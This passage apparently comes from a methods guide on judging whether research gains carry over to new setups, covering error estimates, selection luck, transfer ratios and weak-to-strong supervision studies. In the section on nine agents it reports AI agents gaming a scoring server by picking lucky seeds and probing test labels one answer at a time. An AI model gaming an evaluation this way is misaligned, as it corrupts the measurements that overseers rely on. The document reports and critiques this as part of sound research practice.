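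Claude Code's version solved six more development tasks than the original program but only one more test task, so its gain fell by 14.8 points between development and test. If 22 percent of task outcomes differed between the two programs, that fall has a standard error of about 9.7 points. Arbor gained 13.9 points in development and 7.5 on the test, solving one fewer development task than Claude Code and three more test tasks. Luck could easily have produced these scores, though overfitting is a reasonable suspicion.

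### Repeated runs and training seeds

Many methods give different results each time they run. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, studied how to improve a coding agent's *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools, returns their results and decides when the work is finished. Their own method, TransHarness, adds reminders that appear in certain situations. For example, after an agent's own tests pass, a reminder may prompt it to check whether the tests cover every requirement. They built the reminders from runs on 100 programming tasks and tested them on 113 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. In one comparison, they ran the original and improved harnesses three times each:

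| Run | Original harness solved | TransHarness solved | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 87 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 83 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 85 | 85 | 0.0 |

The average gain was 3.2 points, but the first run alone would have given almost twice that, and the third alone would have given no gain.

The three runs give 339 pairs of outcomes, but the pairs aren't independent, because a task that suits TransHarness in one run probably suits it in all three. Xia and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together, and found a 95 percent interval from −2.4 to 8.8. Treating the pairs as independent would have given −1.8 to 8.3. The difference is small here, but it grows as runs of the same task agree more closely, and if every run repeated the first, the extra runs would add no information.

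Of the 339 pairs, 77 (23 percent) changed outcome, so the share in the invented example is realistic. At that rate, the researchers would have needed about 1,700 independent pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 3.2 points.

Across three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of harness, all twelve average gains were positive, which is more convincing than this one result. If TransHarness made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The comparisons share tasks, so they are not fully independent, but it still seems likely that the procedure helps on average. Xia and colleagues built new reminders for each combination of model and harness, so the pattern supports the procedure more than any particular set of reminders.

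Training adds another source of variation. Two models trained with the same recipe and different seeds will usually have slightly different scores, and testing either on more items doesn't remove that difference. Suppose that these scores have a standard deviation of τ, and that the researcher trains s models with the method and s with the baseline. The standard error of the average gain is then roughly

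√((c − g²)/n + 2τ²/s).

With τ = 2 points and one model each, the second term alone contributes 2.8 points, which raises the standard error in the example from 2.05 to 3.5 on the original setup and from 4.65 to 5.4 on the variant. To detect a gain of 5 points with 80 percent probability, the researcher would need at least three seeds each, even with unlimited items. With five seeds each, about 1,400 items would be enough, and with ten, about 900. When the method involves training, it often makes sense to run a second or third seed before adding items.

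### Luck in picking the winner

The calculations so far assume that the researcher tested one method. If a search loop tried many and kept the best, the gain measured on the original evaluation is probably larger than the true gain.

Suppose the loop tries 20 equally good methods, and each measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.05 points. The largest of the 20 errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will look about 3.8 points better than it is. A measured gain of 10 points would then correspond to a true gain of about 6.2. A variant with the same true gain would show about 6 points, as the variant in the example did. A smaller gain on the variant therefore doesn't by itself prove that the original gain depended on the setup.

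The size of this effect depends on the number of candidates and on the test:

| Candidates | Inflation with 500 items | Inflation with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 11.7 |

Shrinking the test adds more inflation than trying more candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 on a 500-item test adds 1.3 points, while cutting the test from 500 items to 100 adds nearly 5.

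In practice the inflation is usually smaller, for two reasons. First, the methods normally share the same test items and baseline run. If the items happen to be easy for all of them, or the baseline happens to do badly, every gain rises together and the choice of winner isn't affected. If the errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 20 methods and 500 items, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 3.8 points to 2.7, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 1.7.

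Second, the methods are rarely all equally good. If their true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and the errors are independent, the best of 20 will look about 10 points better than the average method, but only about 1.5 points of that will be luck. When the spread of measured gains is wide compared with the standard error, most of the winner's lead is probably real.

If you rerun the original comparison on a fresh sample, you don't have to estimate any of this. The new gain isn't inflated by selection luck, so it is the better figure to compare with the gain on the variant.

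### Three measures of transfer

The simplest measure is the gain on the variant in points. A second is the transfer ratio, the gain on the variant divided by the gain on the original setup. In the example, this ratio is 0.6. A third is the share of headroom closed. The baseline leaves 40 percent of items unsolved in both setups, so the method closes 25 percent of the headroom on the original and 15 percent on the variant.

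These measures can rank the same results differently. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues had Arbor improve a *search harness*, the program that lets a language model look up information and answer questions. Arbor improved the harness using BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The final version runs several independent searches, collects the candidate answers with their evidence, and picks the answer whose evidence satisfies the most parts of the question. They then tested this version unchanged on two other benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and DeepSearchQA. The last three columns are calculated from their scores.

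| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio | Headroom closed | Gain as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 45.33 | 67.67 | 22.3 | | 41% | 49% |
| HLE | 25.50 | 31.50 | 6.0 | 0.27 | 8% | 24% |
| DeepSearchQA | 61.00 | 69.00 | 8.0 | 0.36 | 21% | 13% |

The harness closed more than twice as large a share of the headroom on DeepSearchQA as on HLE. But its gain as a share of the baseline's score, the measure Ning and colleagues used in their study of molecular properties, was almost twice as large on HLE. The absolute gains are only two points apart. It is therefore best to choose the measure before the run and to report the baseline's score and the absolute gain whichever measure is chosen, since readers can calculate the others from those.

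The gain in points is usually the most useful measure for deciding whether to use a method, because it gives the number of extra items solved. Headroom closed is better for comparing setups whose baselines differ a lot, although it becomes noisy near the top of the scale. The transfer ratio measures how much of the first result survived. Based on the ratio here, users of the new harness should expect roughly a third of the BrowseComp gain on other search tasks, which readers would not learn from the statement "the harness transfers".

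Even that estimate is uncertain. Jin and colleagues give margins of 6.76 and 6.41 points for the two DeepSearchQA scores, which match 95 percent intervals for 200 questions. The interval for the gain is about −1 to 17 points if we treat the scores as independent, but it would be about 2 to 14 if only 22 percent of the questions changed outcome. To tell which is right, we would need to know how many questions went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which the published totals don't show.

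The denominator, a gain of 22.3 points, may also be slightly too large. In the paper's algorithm, Arbor accepts a change only if it raises the score on the test questions, though the description of this experiment mentions only development feedback. If the 300 BrowseComp test questions did influence which changes Arbor accepted, the gain is slightly inflated and both ratios are a little low. This can't matter much, because Arbor accepted only three changes in this search and the gain is more than five standard errors from zero.

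### When ratios mislead

Error in either gain affects the transfer ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.6 and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.75, which includes both a small loss on the shifted variant and a gain much larger than the original. The interval was calculated with Fieller's method, which allows for error in the denominator.

The problem gets worse as the original gain approaches zero. Suppose the original gain had been 2 points, with the same standard error of 2.05. The true gain could easily be 0.5 points or −1 point. If the variant showed a gain of 3 points, the measured ratio would be 1.5, but dividing by those true gains would give 6 or −3. No finite interval would describe the uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, a transfer ratio is worth reporting only if the original gain is at least three or four standard errors above zero.

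In Ning and colleagues' MoleculeNet results, the changes to the training data produced a gain of only 0.001 on both validation and test, so the ratio of 1 is not good evidence of transfer. The improved model code gained 0.005 more on test than on validation, which makes its ratio about 1.3. Such a small difference over ten prediction tasks could easily be noise, so it doesn't show that the method works better on unseen molecules.

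When gains are averaged over tasks, the ratio can also depend on very few results. Ning and colleagues built a combined pipeline that used the kind of change that had done best on validation for each task. Across the 22 tasks in the TDC collection, its average gain fell from 0.054 on validation to 0.013 on the test, a ratio of 0.24. Only 12 of the 22 tasks improved. One task, predicting which drugs a particular liver enzyme breaks down, gained 0.172. That was about 60 percent of the total gain, and the ratio would have been much lower without it.

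Transfer ratios near zero need the same care. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned two text-to-image models. They drew four sets of 500 prompts, A to D, from the same generator. On set A, they tried 26 settings for one model and 24 for the other. They then picked the best setting for each model and measured its gain over the default settings on sets B, C and D. Two automatic scorers, VQAScore and LMM4LMM, graded the images.

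| Model | Scorer | Transfer ratios on B, C and D | Rank among all settings on B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | VQAScore | −0.11, 0.14, 0.14 | 23, 21 and 22 of 26 |
| SD3.5 Medium | LMM4LMM | −0.14, 0.06, 0.12 | 24, 19 and 15 of 26 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | VQAScore | −0.0023, −0.0002, −0.0018 | 3, 6 and 4 of 24 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | LMM4LMM | −0.0028, −0.0010, −0.0004 | 4, 5 and 4 of 24 |

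Although the new prompts are only a fresh sample, almost none of the gain for SD3.5 Medium carried over to them, and the winning settings did worse on them than most of the settings they had outscored. When Wang and colleagues averaged the five best settings from set A, the VQAScore ratios rose to between 0.12 and 0.37. These ratios are still low, but the increase suggests that picking a single winner made the problem worse.

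The ratios for FLUX are even closer to zero, but the chosen settings ranked between third and sixth on every new set, so the choice carried over fairly well by rank. A low ratio and a good rank can occur together if the default settings are also among the best on the new prompts, because the chosen settings then have little room to improve on them.

Selection luck doesn't easily explain the FLUX ratios. If luck had produced the gain on set A, the gains on the other sets should vary by a similar amount, and the ratios would vary by tenths. Instead, all six are within 0.003 of zero, so the gain on A was hundreds of times larger than any difference on B, C or D. Set A, or the way the default settings ran on it, may have been unusual, but Wang and colleagues report only the ratios and ranks, and it is impossible to tell without the gains themselves. They conclude that tuning on one prompt set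 doesn't reliably carry over to another, which the SD3.5 results support better than the FLUX results do.

### Rescued failures and broken successes

A gain can also change because the baseline is stronger on the variant, even if the method does exactly the same thing to each kind of item. Let p be the baseline's success rate, r the share of its failures that the method rescues, and q the share of its successes that the method breaks. Failures make up 1 − p of all items, so the method adds (1 − p)r and loses pq:

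gain = (1 − p)r − pq.

On the original setup in the example, p = 0.6, r = 80/200 = 0.4 and q = 30/300 = 0.1. The gain is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10. Now keep r and q fixed and let the baseline improve:

| Baseline solves | Rescued | Broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 3 | 25 |
| 60% | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | −5 |

The same method is very useful with a weak baseline and harmful with a strong one, because the gain is positive only if q is smaller than r(1 − p)/p. Dividing the gain by the headroom doesn't remove this dependence on the baseline, because the share of headroom closed is r − qp/(1 − p), which equals r only for a method that breaks nothing. In practice, r and q would also change with the baseline, since the failures that remain for a stronger baseline tend to be harder to rescue.

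Xia and colleagues used this formula to explain why harness improvements often fail to help strong agents. They compared TransHarness with three other ways of improving a harness, starting from the same model, harness and set of 100 programming tasks. One, Meta-Harness, has an AI agent rewrite the harness's code using the code, scores and records of earlier versions. The resulting harness scored 2.0 points higher on the original tasks but lowered the DeepSWE score from 73.2 to 69.0. The second and third columns below are percentages of all 339 pairs of runs, and r and q are calculated from them.

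| Method | Rescued | Broken | Gain on DeepSWE | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 | 47% | 23% |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 49% | 18% |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | 0.3 | 43% | 15% |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 48% | 13% |

Meta-Harness rescued almost as many failures as TransHarness, so some of its improvements did transfer to DeepSWE. It lost points because it also broke 57 of the 248 runs in which the original harness had succeeded. With its rescue rate and a baseline at 73 percent, it would have matched the original harness at q = 17 percent. With a baseline at 90 percent, q would have to be about 5 percent. Someone who saw only the overall score would have thought the new harness useless on DeepSWE, but the two rates are a reason to keep the changes and limit when they apply.

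The comparison warrants caution. If the pairs were independent, the interval for the loss would be about −10 to 2 points, so the loss might be due to chance. The original two-point gain is no more certain, because Xia and colleagues scored only one Meta-Harness candidate, using 200 runs, and two points is about four runs. The transfer ratio would be about −2, which has no useful meaning. RRSI's figures come from a candidate that its acceptance rule had rejected, so in normal use RRSI would have kept the original harness.

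The rates r and q also include changes that the method didn't cause. If an unchanged harness solves a task 70 percent of the time, two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time, and half of these disagreements will look like rescues and half like breaks. They cancel on average, so they don't bias the gain, but they make a method look more disruptive than it is. Comparing two baseline runs on the variant shows how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

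Xia and colleagues give a second formula for methods that act only in some runs, such as a reminder that appears after a passing test. The gain is av, where a is the share of runs in which the method acts and v is its average effect in those runs. A method that acts in 40 percent of runs and raises success in them by 25 points has a gain of 10 points. If the gain falls to 6 points, the method could be acting in only 24 percent of runs, or it could be acting as often but raising success by only 15 points. Recording when the method acts lets the researcher tell which has happened.

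### Reading the result

The table is based on an assumed original gain of 10 points, with a standard error of 2.05, measured again on a fresh sample to remove the bias from choosing the method that scored best. The last row uses a smaller original gain.

| Gain on the variant (95% interval) | Reading |
|---|---|
| 9 (6 to 12) | Most or all of the gain carried over. |
| 4 (1 to 7) | Some of the gain carried over. The drop of 6 points has a standard error of 2.6, so it is probably real. |
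| 0 (−3 to 3) | At most about a third of the gain carried over. |
| 6 (−3 to 15) | Undecided. The variant needs more items. |
| −6 (−11 to −1) | The method does harm on this variant. Comparing r and q shows whether it still rescues failures. |
| 1 (−1 to 3), with the baseline at 97% | Uninformative, because even a perfect method could gain only 3 points. |
| 5 (2 to 8), with an original gain of 2 (−2 to 6) | The method helps on the variant, but the transfer ratio of 2.5 means nothing. |

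## When the gain does not carry over

If a method gains 10 points on the original setup and nothing on the variant, the first gain may have depended on something in the original setup. A small test, a task with no room for improvement, a bug or a badly chosen setting can also produce this result. These take less work to check, so it makes sense to rule them out first.

### An order of diagnosis

The researcher should ask whether the result is precise enough, whether the variant has headroom, whether the method is properly implemented and tuned there, and whether the ability it relies on is present. Only then is it worth asking whether the gain was specific to the original setup. The order matters because an early problem makes the later tests hard to read. Nobody can find the bug behind a drop that was only noise. For each step there is a fairly cheap run that separates two explanations:

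| Explanations to separate | Run | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, or a real loss | Method and baseline on more items or with new training seeds | If the gain returns, the loss was probably chance. |
| No headroom, or an ineffective method | A reference known to work, such as a model trained on correct labels | If the reference doesn't beat the baseline either, the variant can't show a gain. |
| Poor implementation or tuning, or a missing ability | The variant's code on the original setup, then a few other settings on the variant | If the original gain is gone, suspect the code. If another setting restores the gain on the variant, the problem was tuning. |
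| A missing ability, or a gain specific to the original setup | The method on the variant, with the ability supplied from outside | If the gain returns, the ability was missing. |

The first of these runs is often unnecessary, because the interval for the gain already shows whether the result is precise enough.

Bugs are likely because a variant usually needs new code, such as a different data loader or prompt format. One comparison can check for them, since the new code should reproduce the original gain when run on the original data. Reading the training logs also helps, because a run whose loss jumped halfway through is weak evidence about the method. Experiments in 2026 found that some training effects appear only at learning rates well above the usual ones, even when the lower-rate runs last much longer. The settings tried for both the method and the baseline should therefore include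 a high learning rate.

The researcher can often directly measure an ability the method depends on. If a method asks a model to check its arithmetic by writing code, a few dozen small programming tasks will show whether the model can write the code at all. A stronger test is to supply the ability, for example by having a better model write the checking code while everything else stays the same. If the gain returns, the method's design works on the variant, but the model used there can't carry it out.

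If none of this restores the gain, it was probably specific to the original setup, but elimination is only weak evidence for this. A more direct test is to restore the changed properties one at a time. If the variant used a new model and new data, the researcher can run the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data. If the gain returns only with the old data, it probably depends on that data.

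### How often the method acts and how much it helps

The previous section split the gain of a method that acts only in some runs into two factors. Call the share of runs in which it acts its *exposure* and its average effect in those runs its *value*, so that the gain is exposure times value. Take an invented reminder that tells a coding agent to reread the task after its own tests pass:

| | Exposure | Value | Gain |
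|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Variant | 20% | 10 points | 2 points |

The gain fell by 8 points. Write a and v for exposure and value, with P for the original setup and Q for the variant. Xia and colleagues split the change as

a(Q)v(Q) − a(P)v(P) = [a(Q) − a(P)]·v(P) + a(Q)·[v(Q) − v(P)].

The share of the loss assigned to each factor depends on which one changes first. Changing exposure first gives −0.3 × 20 = −6 for exposure and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for value, so exposure seems to account for three quarters of the loss. Changing value first gives 0.5 × (−10) = −5 for value and −0.3 × 10 = −3 for exposure, so value seems to account for most of it. When both factors change, it is better to report the two factors themselves than a percentage for each.

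The two kinds of loss need different fixes. If exposure fell, the trigger may match the output of only one testing program. If value fell, the reminder appears at the right moments but its advice doesn't suit the new tasks.

Exposure takes almost no compute to measure, because the researcher can count how often the reminder would have appeared in stored baseline runs. Xia and colleagues screened reminders this way before any new run. They paired successful and failed runs of the same task and rejected a reminder if it would have appeared in both runs of at least 90 percent of pairs, or in only the successful run more often than in only the failed run. The count also limits the possible gain, since a reminder that appears in 5 percent of runs can't raise the success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

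The reminder's value is harder to measure. One way is to record when the trigger would have fired in the baseline, without showing the reminder, and compare the success rate of those runs with that of the runs where the reminder appeared. The two groups are comparable because nothing differs before the first reminder. But if the trigger fires in 20 percent of runs, 100 runs per side leave only about 20 on each side to compare, and the standard error of the difference can be as large as 16 percentage points. A more precise method for the same compute is to save the agent's state when the trigger fires and continue from it several times with and without the reminder.

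Xia and colleagues also changed timing and advice separately. Their full system solved 76.4 percent of the DeepSWE tasks. When they kept the advice but delivered it at the first opportunity, the score fell to 72.6 percent. When they kept the timing but gave a fixed correction instead of advice to reconsider the evidence, it fell to 65.5 percent. The 3.8-point drop from early delivery could easily be chance. If a quarter of the outcomes differ between two systems, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 2.7 points, even treating all 339 runs as independent. The 10.9-point drop is much harder to explain by chance, so the advice clearly mattered, while the evidence for timing is suggestive.

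A training method affects every run, so its exposure in this sense is always 1. For such methods, it is more useful to count how many answers or training labels the method changes and how many of those changes are corrections.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

*Weak-to-strong supervision* means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. AI safety researchers study it as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models that are better than they are at the task. The strong model might just copy its teacher's mistakes, or it might infer the task from the imperfect labels and outperform its teacher.

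The score for this comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) as

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 0.75. A student no better than its teacher gets 0.

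Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained models from the GPT-4 family in three settings: 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their baseline was to train directly on the weak labels. On the language tasks they improved on it with a *confidence loss*, which trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer:

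target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student gives it 0.8, and the rounding threshold is below 0.8, so the student's answer rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The student therefore keeps its own answer and becomes more confident in it. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

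None of their methods worked consistently in all three settings. On chess, they got better results from *bootstrapping*, in which the teacher trains a slightly larger model, which trains a larger one, and so on. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the conversations without the preference labels, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the paper, the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

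Part of the difficulty on chess is in the implementation. The loss sets its rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes". That suits balanced yes-or-no tasks, but a chess position can have dozens of legal moves, and Burns and colleagues say the balancing is practical only with few classes. A poor result on chess would therefore be weak evidence against the general idea of reinforcing the student's own predictions.

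This doesn't explain the result on reward modelling, where the student chooses between two replies. A missing ability might, because the confidence loss can help only if the student is often right when its teacher is wrong. On the language tasks, the loss made students agree less with their teachers, mostly on examples where the teacher was wrong, so its changes were mostly useful. Measuring agreement the same way on the preference data would show whether the loss changed few answers there or changed them for the worse. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why plain training gives different results on language tasks and reward modelling, and they warn that they did not tune every method optimally.

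"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives a better explanation for why the gain from bootstrapping on chess did not carry over. On chess, plain training recovered a smaller share of the performance gap as the student grew further ahead of its teacher, so several small steps lost less than one large one. The share recovered did not fall in this way on language tasks or reward modelling, and in preliminary experiments bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

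The confidence loss's performance also depended on model size, and with the smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later tried it with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The group excluded four of its 25 datasets because every model scored above 0.999 out of 1 on them, leaving no gap to recover. The loss beat plain training on 16 of the other 21. If it made no difference, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3 percent of the time. But a test of the average improvement gave a probability of 13.5 percent, because the effects varied so much in size. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence for a benefit and notes that the earlier results also suggest a small effect at this scale. The replication is compatible with both a small benefit and none, so it should not be called a failure.

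### Nine agents and a chat dataset

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The gap between the models was large, but each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

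Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, each starting from a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

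That score is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was really a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. One agent repeatedly picked the luckiest random seed and built on it. Agents also worked out test labels by changing one answer and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the evaluation. But disqualifying those entries doesn't remove ordinary selection luck, so results on other datasets are better evidence.

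### From chat to mathematics and code

The researchers had kept two datasets for portability checks, partly because agents working on them directly found shortcuts. The model judges whether proposed solutions are correct, for mathematics problems in one dataset and programming problems in the other. The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and allowed themselves to retune numerical settings but not to add or remove components.

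The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues count both as successes. Anthropic describes 0.47 as double the human baseline, which would put that baseline at about 0.23. The gain on code would then be about 0.24, roughly a third of the 0.74 gain on chat. Neither publication explains the drop. The mathematics result makes it unlikely that most of the original gain came from selection luck.

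The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's *zero-shot* predictions (its answers before any training on the task), which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The researchers had measured zero-shot performance on all three datasets as a baseline, so they could have predicted the failure before running the method.

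The explanation is plausible, but code differs from mathematics in other ways too, so a supply test would make the case much stronger. The researchers could replace the student's zero-shot predictions on code with more accurate ones from a better model and run the method again. They could also make the mathematics predictions as inaccurate as those on code. If the method then failed on mathematics too, poor predictions would be enough to explain the failure on code.

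The reverse test requires care in choosing which predictions to spoil. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error, and the students' results varied widely. A student can average out random errors, but it may learn a systematic one, such as wrong labels on all the longest questions. Flipping mathematics predictions at random could therefore do less damage than the real errors on code, and the method might still show a gain even if the explanation is correct.

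### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, a difference within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method this was. The technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the "EM posterior" method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method, so a reader of either would assume that the method with a PGR of 0.97 had failed. The technical report is probably right, because it is more detailed and links the trial to a specific description of the method. If so, nobody has reported how the 0.97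 method does in production.

The posterior method corrects the teacher's labels before training the student:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example.
3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule to get a corrected probability for each label.
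4. Train the student on these labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose, in a simplified case, that the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70 percent of the time. If the strong model gives B a probability of 88 percent, the corrected probability of A is

(0.7 × 0.12) / (0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88) = 0.24,

so the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B only 55 percent, the corrected probability of A is 0.66, and the label stays as it was. The strong model has to be more than 70 percent sure of B to overrule the teacher.

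Wen and colleagues say the method failed on the production data because the base model's preferences there were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully. The method hardly acted, which is a loss of exposure. The runner-up's failure on code looks more like a loss of value, since that method did act and made things worse. The two failures may have a common cause, because both methods depend on what the strong model predicts before training. Neither publication names the runner-up, so the two methods may even be the same.

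The researchers suspect an *elicitation* failure, meaning that the model had the relevant knowledge but they didn't draw it out. They asked it to answer with a single token, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the full replies. Their explanation is plausible, since it would be surprising if a model that much larger than the original student knew less about which replies are helpful.

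However, the agents' version of the method also used the model's immediate preference between A and B, and it worked on the small model. The method therefore needed the clear single-token preferences found in the original setup. Calling the failure poor elicitation identifies what was missing, but the method as designed was still specific to setups with such preferences. Wen and colleagues similarly write that transfer requires the same structure to appear again in the new setting.

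The preferences may also be weak because the production data contains many pairs of nearly equal replies, in which case better questioning would not help much. The researchers could test the two explanations without any training by scoring a few hundred comparisons that have trusted human labels. They would score them with the single-token question, with reasoning first, and with the probabilities of the full replies. If the last two scores were clearly more accurate, it would be worth running the method again with them. If all three did equally badly, the problem would more likely be the data or what the model knows.

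If better scores didn't restore the gain, the cause would be harder to find, because the trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once. The single result also doesn't settle the earlier steps of the diagnosis. A gain of 0.5 points "within noise" could hide a useful improvement if the noise was large, and the account gives neither an interval nor the distance to the ceiling. Without the distance to the ceiling, a half-point change in an evaluation score can't be compared with a PGR of 0.78. For now, the trial is evidence that the posterior method needs more work before production use, but it shows almost nothing about the agents' best method.

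### What to do next

After a failed check, a researcher can drop the method, narrow the claim, repair the method or run a better check.

Dropping the method is right when the interval rules out a worthwhile gain and the variant was a fair test. It is also reasonable when finding the cause of the failure would take more work than the method could save. But a failure on small models is a poor reason to give up on the method for large ones. Anyone who had tried the confidence loss only with small students would have dropped it and missed its largest gains. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think these ideas might work on more capable ones.

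A narrower claim is useful if it includes a condition that people can check before they use the method. For example, people can check the condition in "Bootstrapping helps when plain training recovers less of the gap as the gap widens" by running plain training alone. "Bootstrapping helps on chess" is a safer claim but is no use to someone with another task. Either claim still needs a test on a new variant that meets its condition.

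Repair makes sense when the diagnosis has found a specific fault. Xia and colleagues had a reminder that told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewer noticed that this would push the agent to change code unrelated to its task, so the team rewrote the reminder to ask the agent to fix only failures caused by its own change. Training logs can reveal other faults. Wen and colleagues describe an idea with a negative PGR whose training had become unstable. A search based only on the score might abandon the idea, while a researcher who read the logs could fix the settings and try again.

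A repair can help the baseline too. If reasoning before answering gave better preferences on the Sonnet data, a simple baseline could train on those preferences directly, without the posterior method. The repaired method should have to beat that baseline on a variant that wasn't used to develop the repair.

A better check makes sense when the result was imprecise or the variant had no headroom. If the method is meant for one particular model, it can also make sense to search on that model directly. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for training methods on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Each trial on such a model takes far more compute than one on a 4-billion-parameter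 student, but the winning method doesn't have to carry over from a small model to a large one.

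## What survival across a small shift supports

If a method keeps its gain on the variant, that is evidence against every explanation of the gain under which the method should have failed there. It does not help to choose among the remaining explanations, because the method should have passed under all of them. In the kernel study, for example, a sumcheck program that stayed fast with three tables could not have owed its speed to special code for two. Its speed might still have depended on the chip, since every run used the same one.

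### How much a pass should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For each explanation,

belief after a pass = belief before × (chance of passing if the explanation is true) / (overall chance of passing).

The table applies the rule to two variants, using invented beliefs and probabilities. The easy variant only rewords the original questions, so even a method that first won through luck or overtuning will usually pass it.

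| Explanation of the gain | Belief before | Chance of passing the demanding variant | Belief after | Chance of passing the easy variant | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method works for the claimed reason | 40% | 80% | 62% | 95% | 41% |
| Luck, or tuning to the original cases | 40% | 10% | 8% | 90% | 39% |
| A shortcut that both versions contain | 20% | 80% | 31% | 95% | 20% |

The overall chance of passing the demanding variant is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52, so a pass raises the belief that the method works from 40 percent to 0.32/0.52, or 62 percent. The overall chance of passing the easy variant is 93 percent, and a pass raises the belief by only one point. It could not have risen above 0.40/0.93, or 43 percent, because the belief after a pass can never exceed the belief before it divided by the overall chance of passing.

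Passing the demanding variant also raises the probability of a shortcut from 20 to 31 percent. A working method remains twice as likely as a shortcut, the same ratio as before the run.

Easy variants are common in practice. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some language models by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training problems and others directly on its test problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 68.8 percent to 74.8 percent when trained on the training problems, and to 74.4 percent when trained on the test problems. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, training on the test problems never gave an advantage of more than about 1.5 percent. The researchers conclude that unseen test problems no longer measure generalisation for this kind of training. A more favourable interpretation is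 that the models learned something that applies to the whole benchmark. Either way, nearly every model trained this way will keep its gain on new problems from the same benchmark, so keeping it there is weak evidence that the gain extends any further.

A researcher can check how easy a variant is by running a decoy, a method known to depend on the original setup. For sumcheck, the decoy could be a program with fast code for two tables and the ordinary loop for everything else. If the decoy keeps its gain on the variant, the variant can't detect that kind of dependence, so a pass by the real method is no evidence that the method lacks it.

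### A shortcut in both versions

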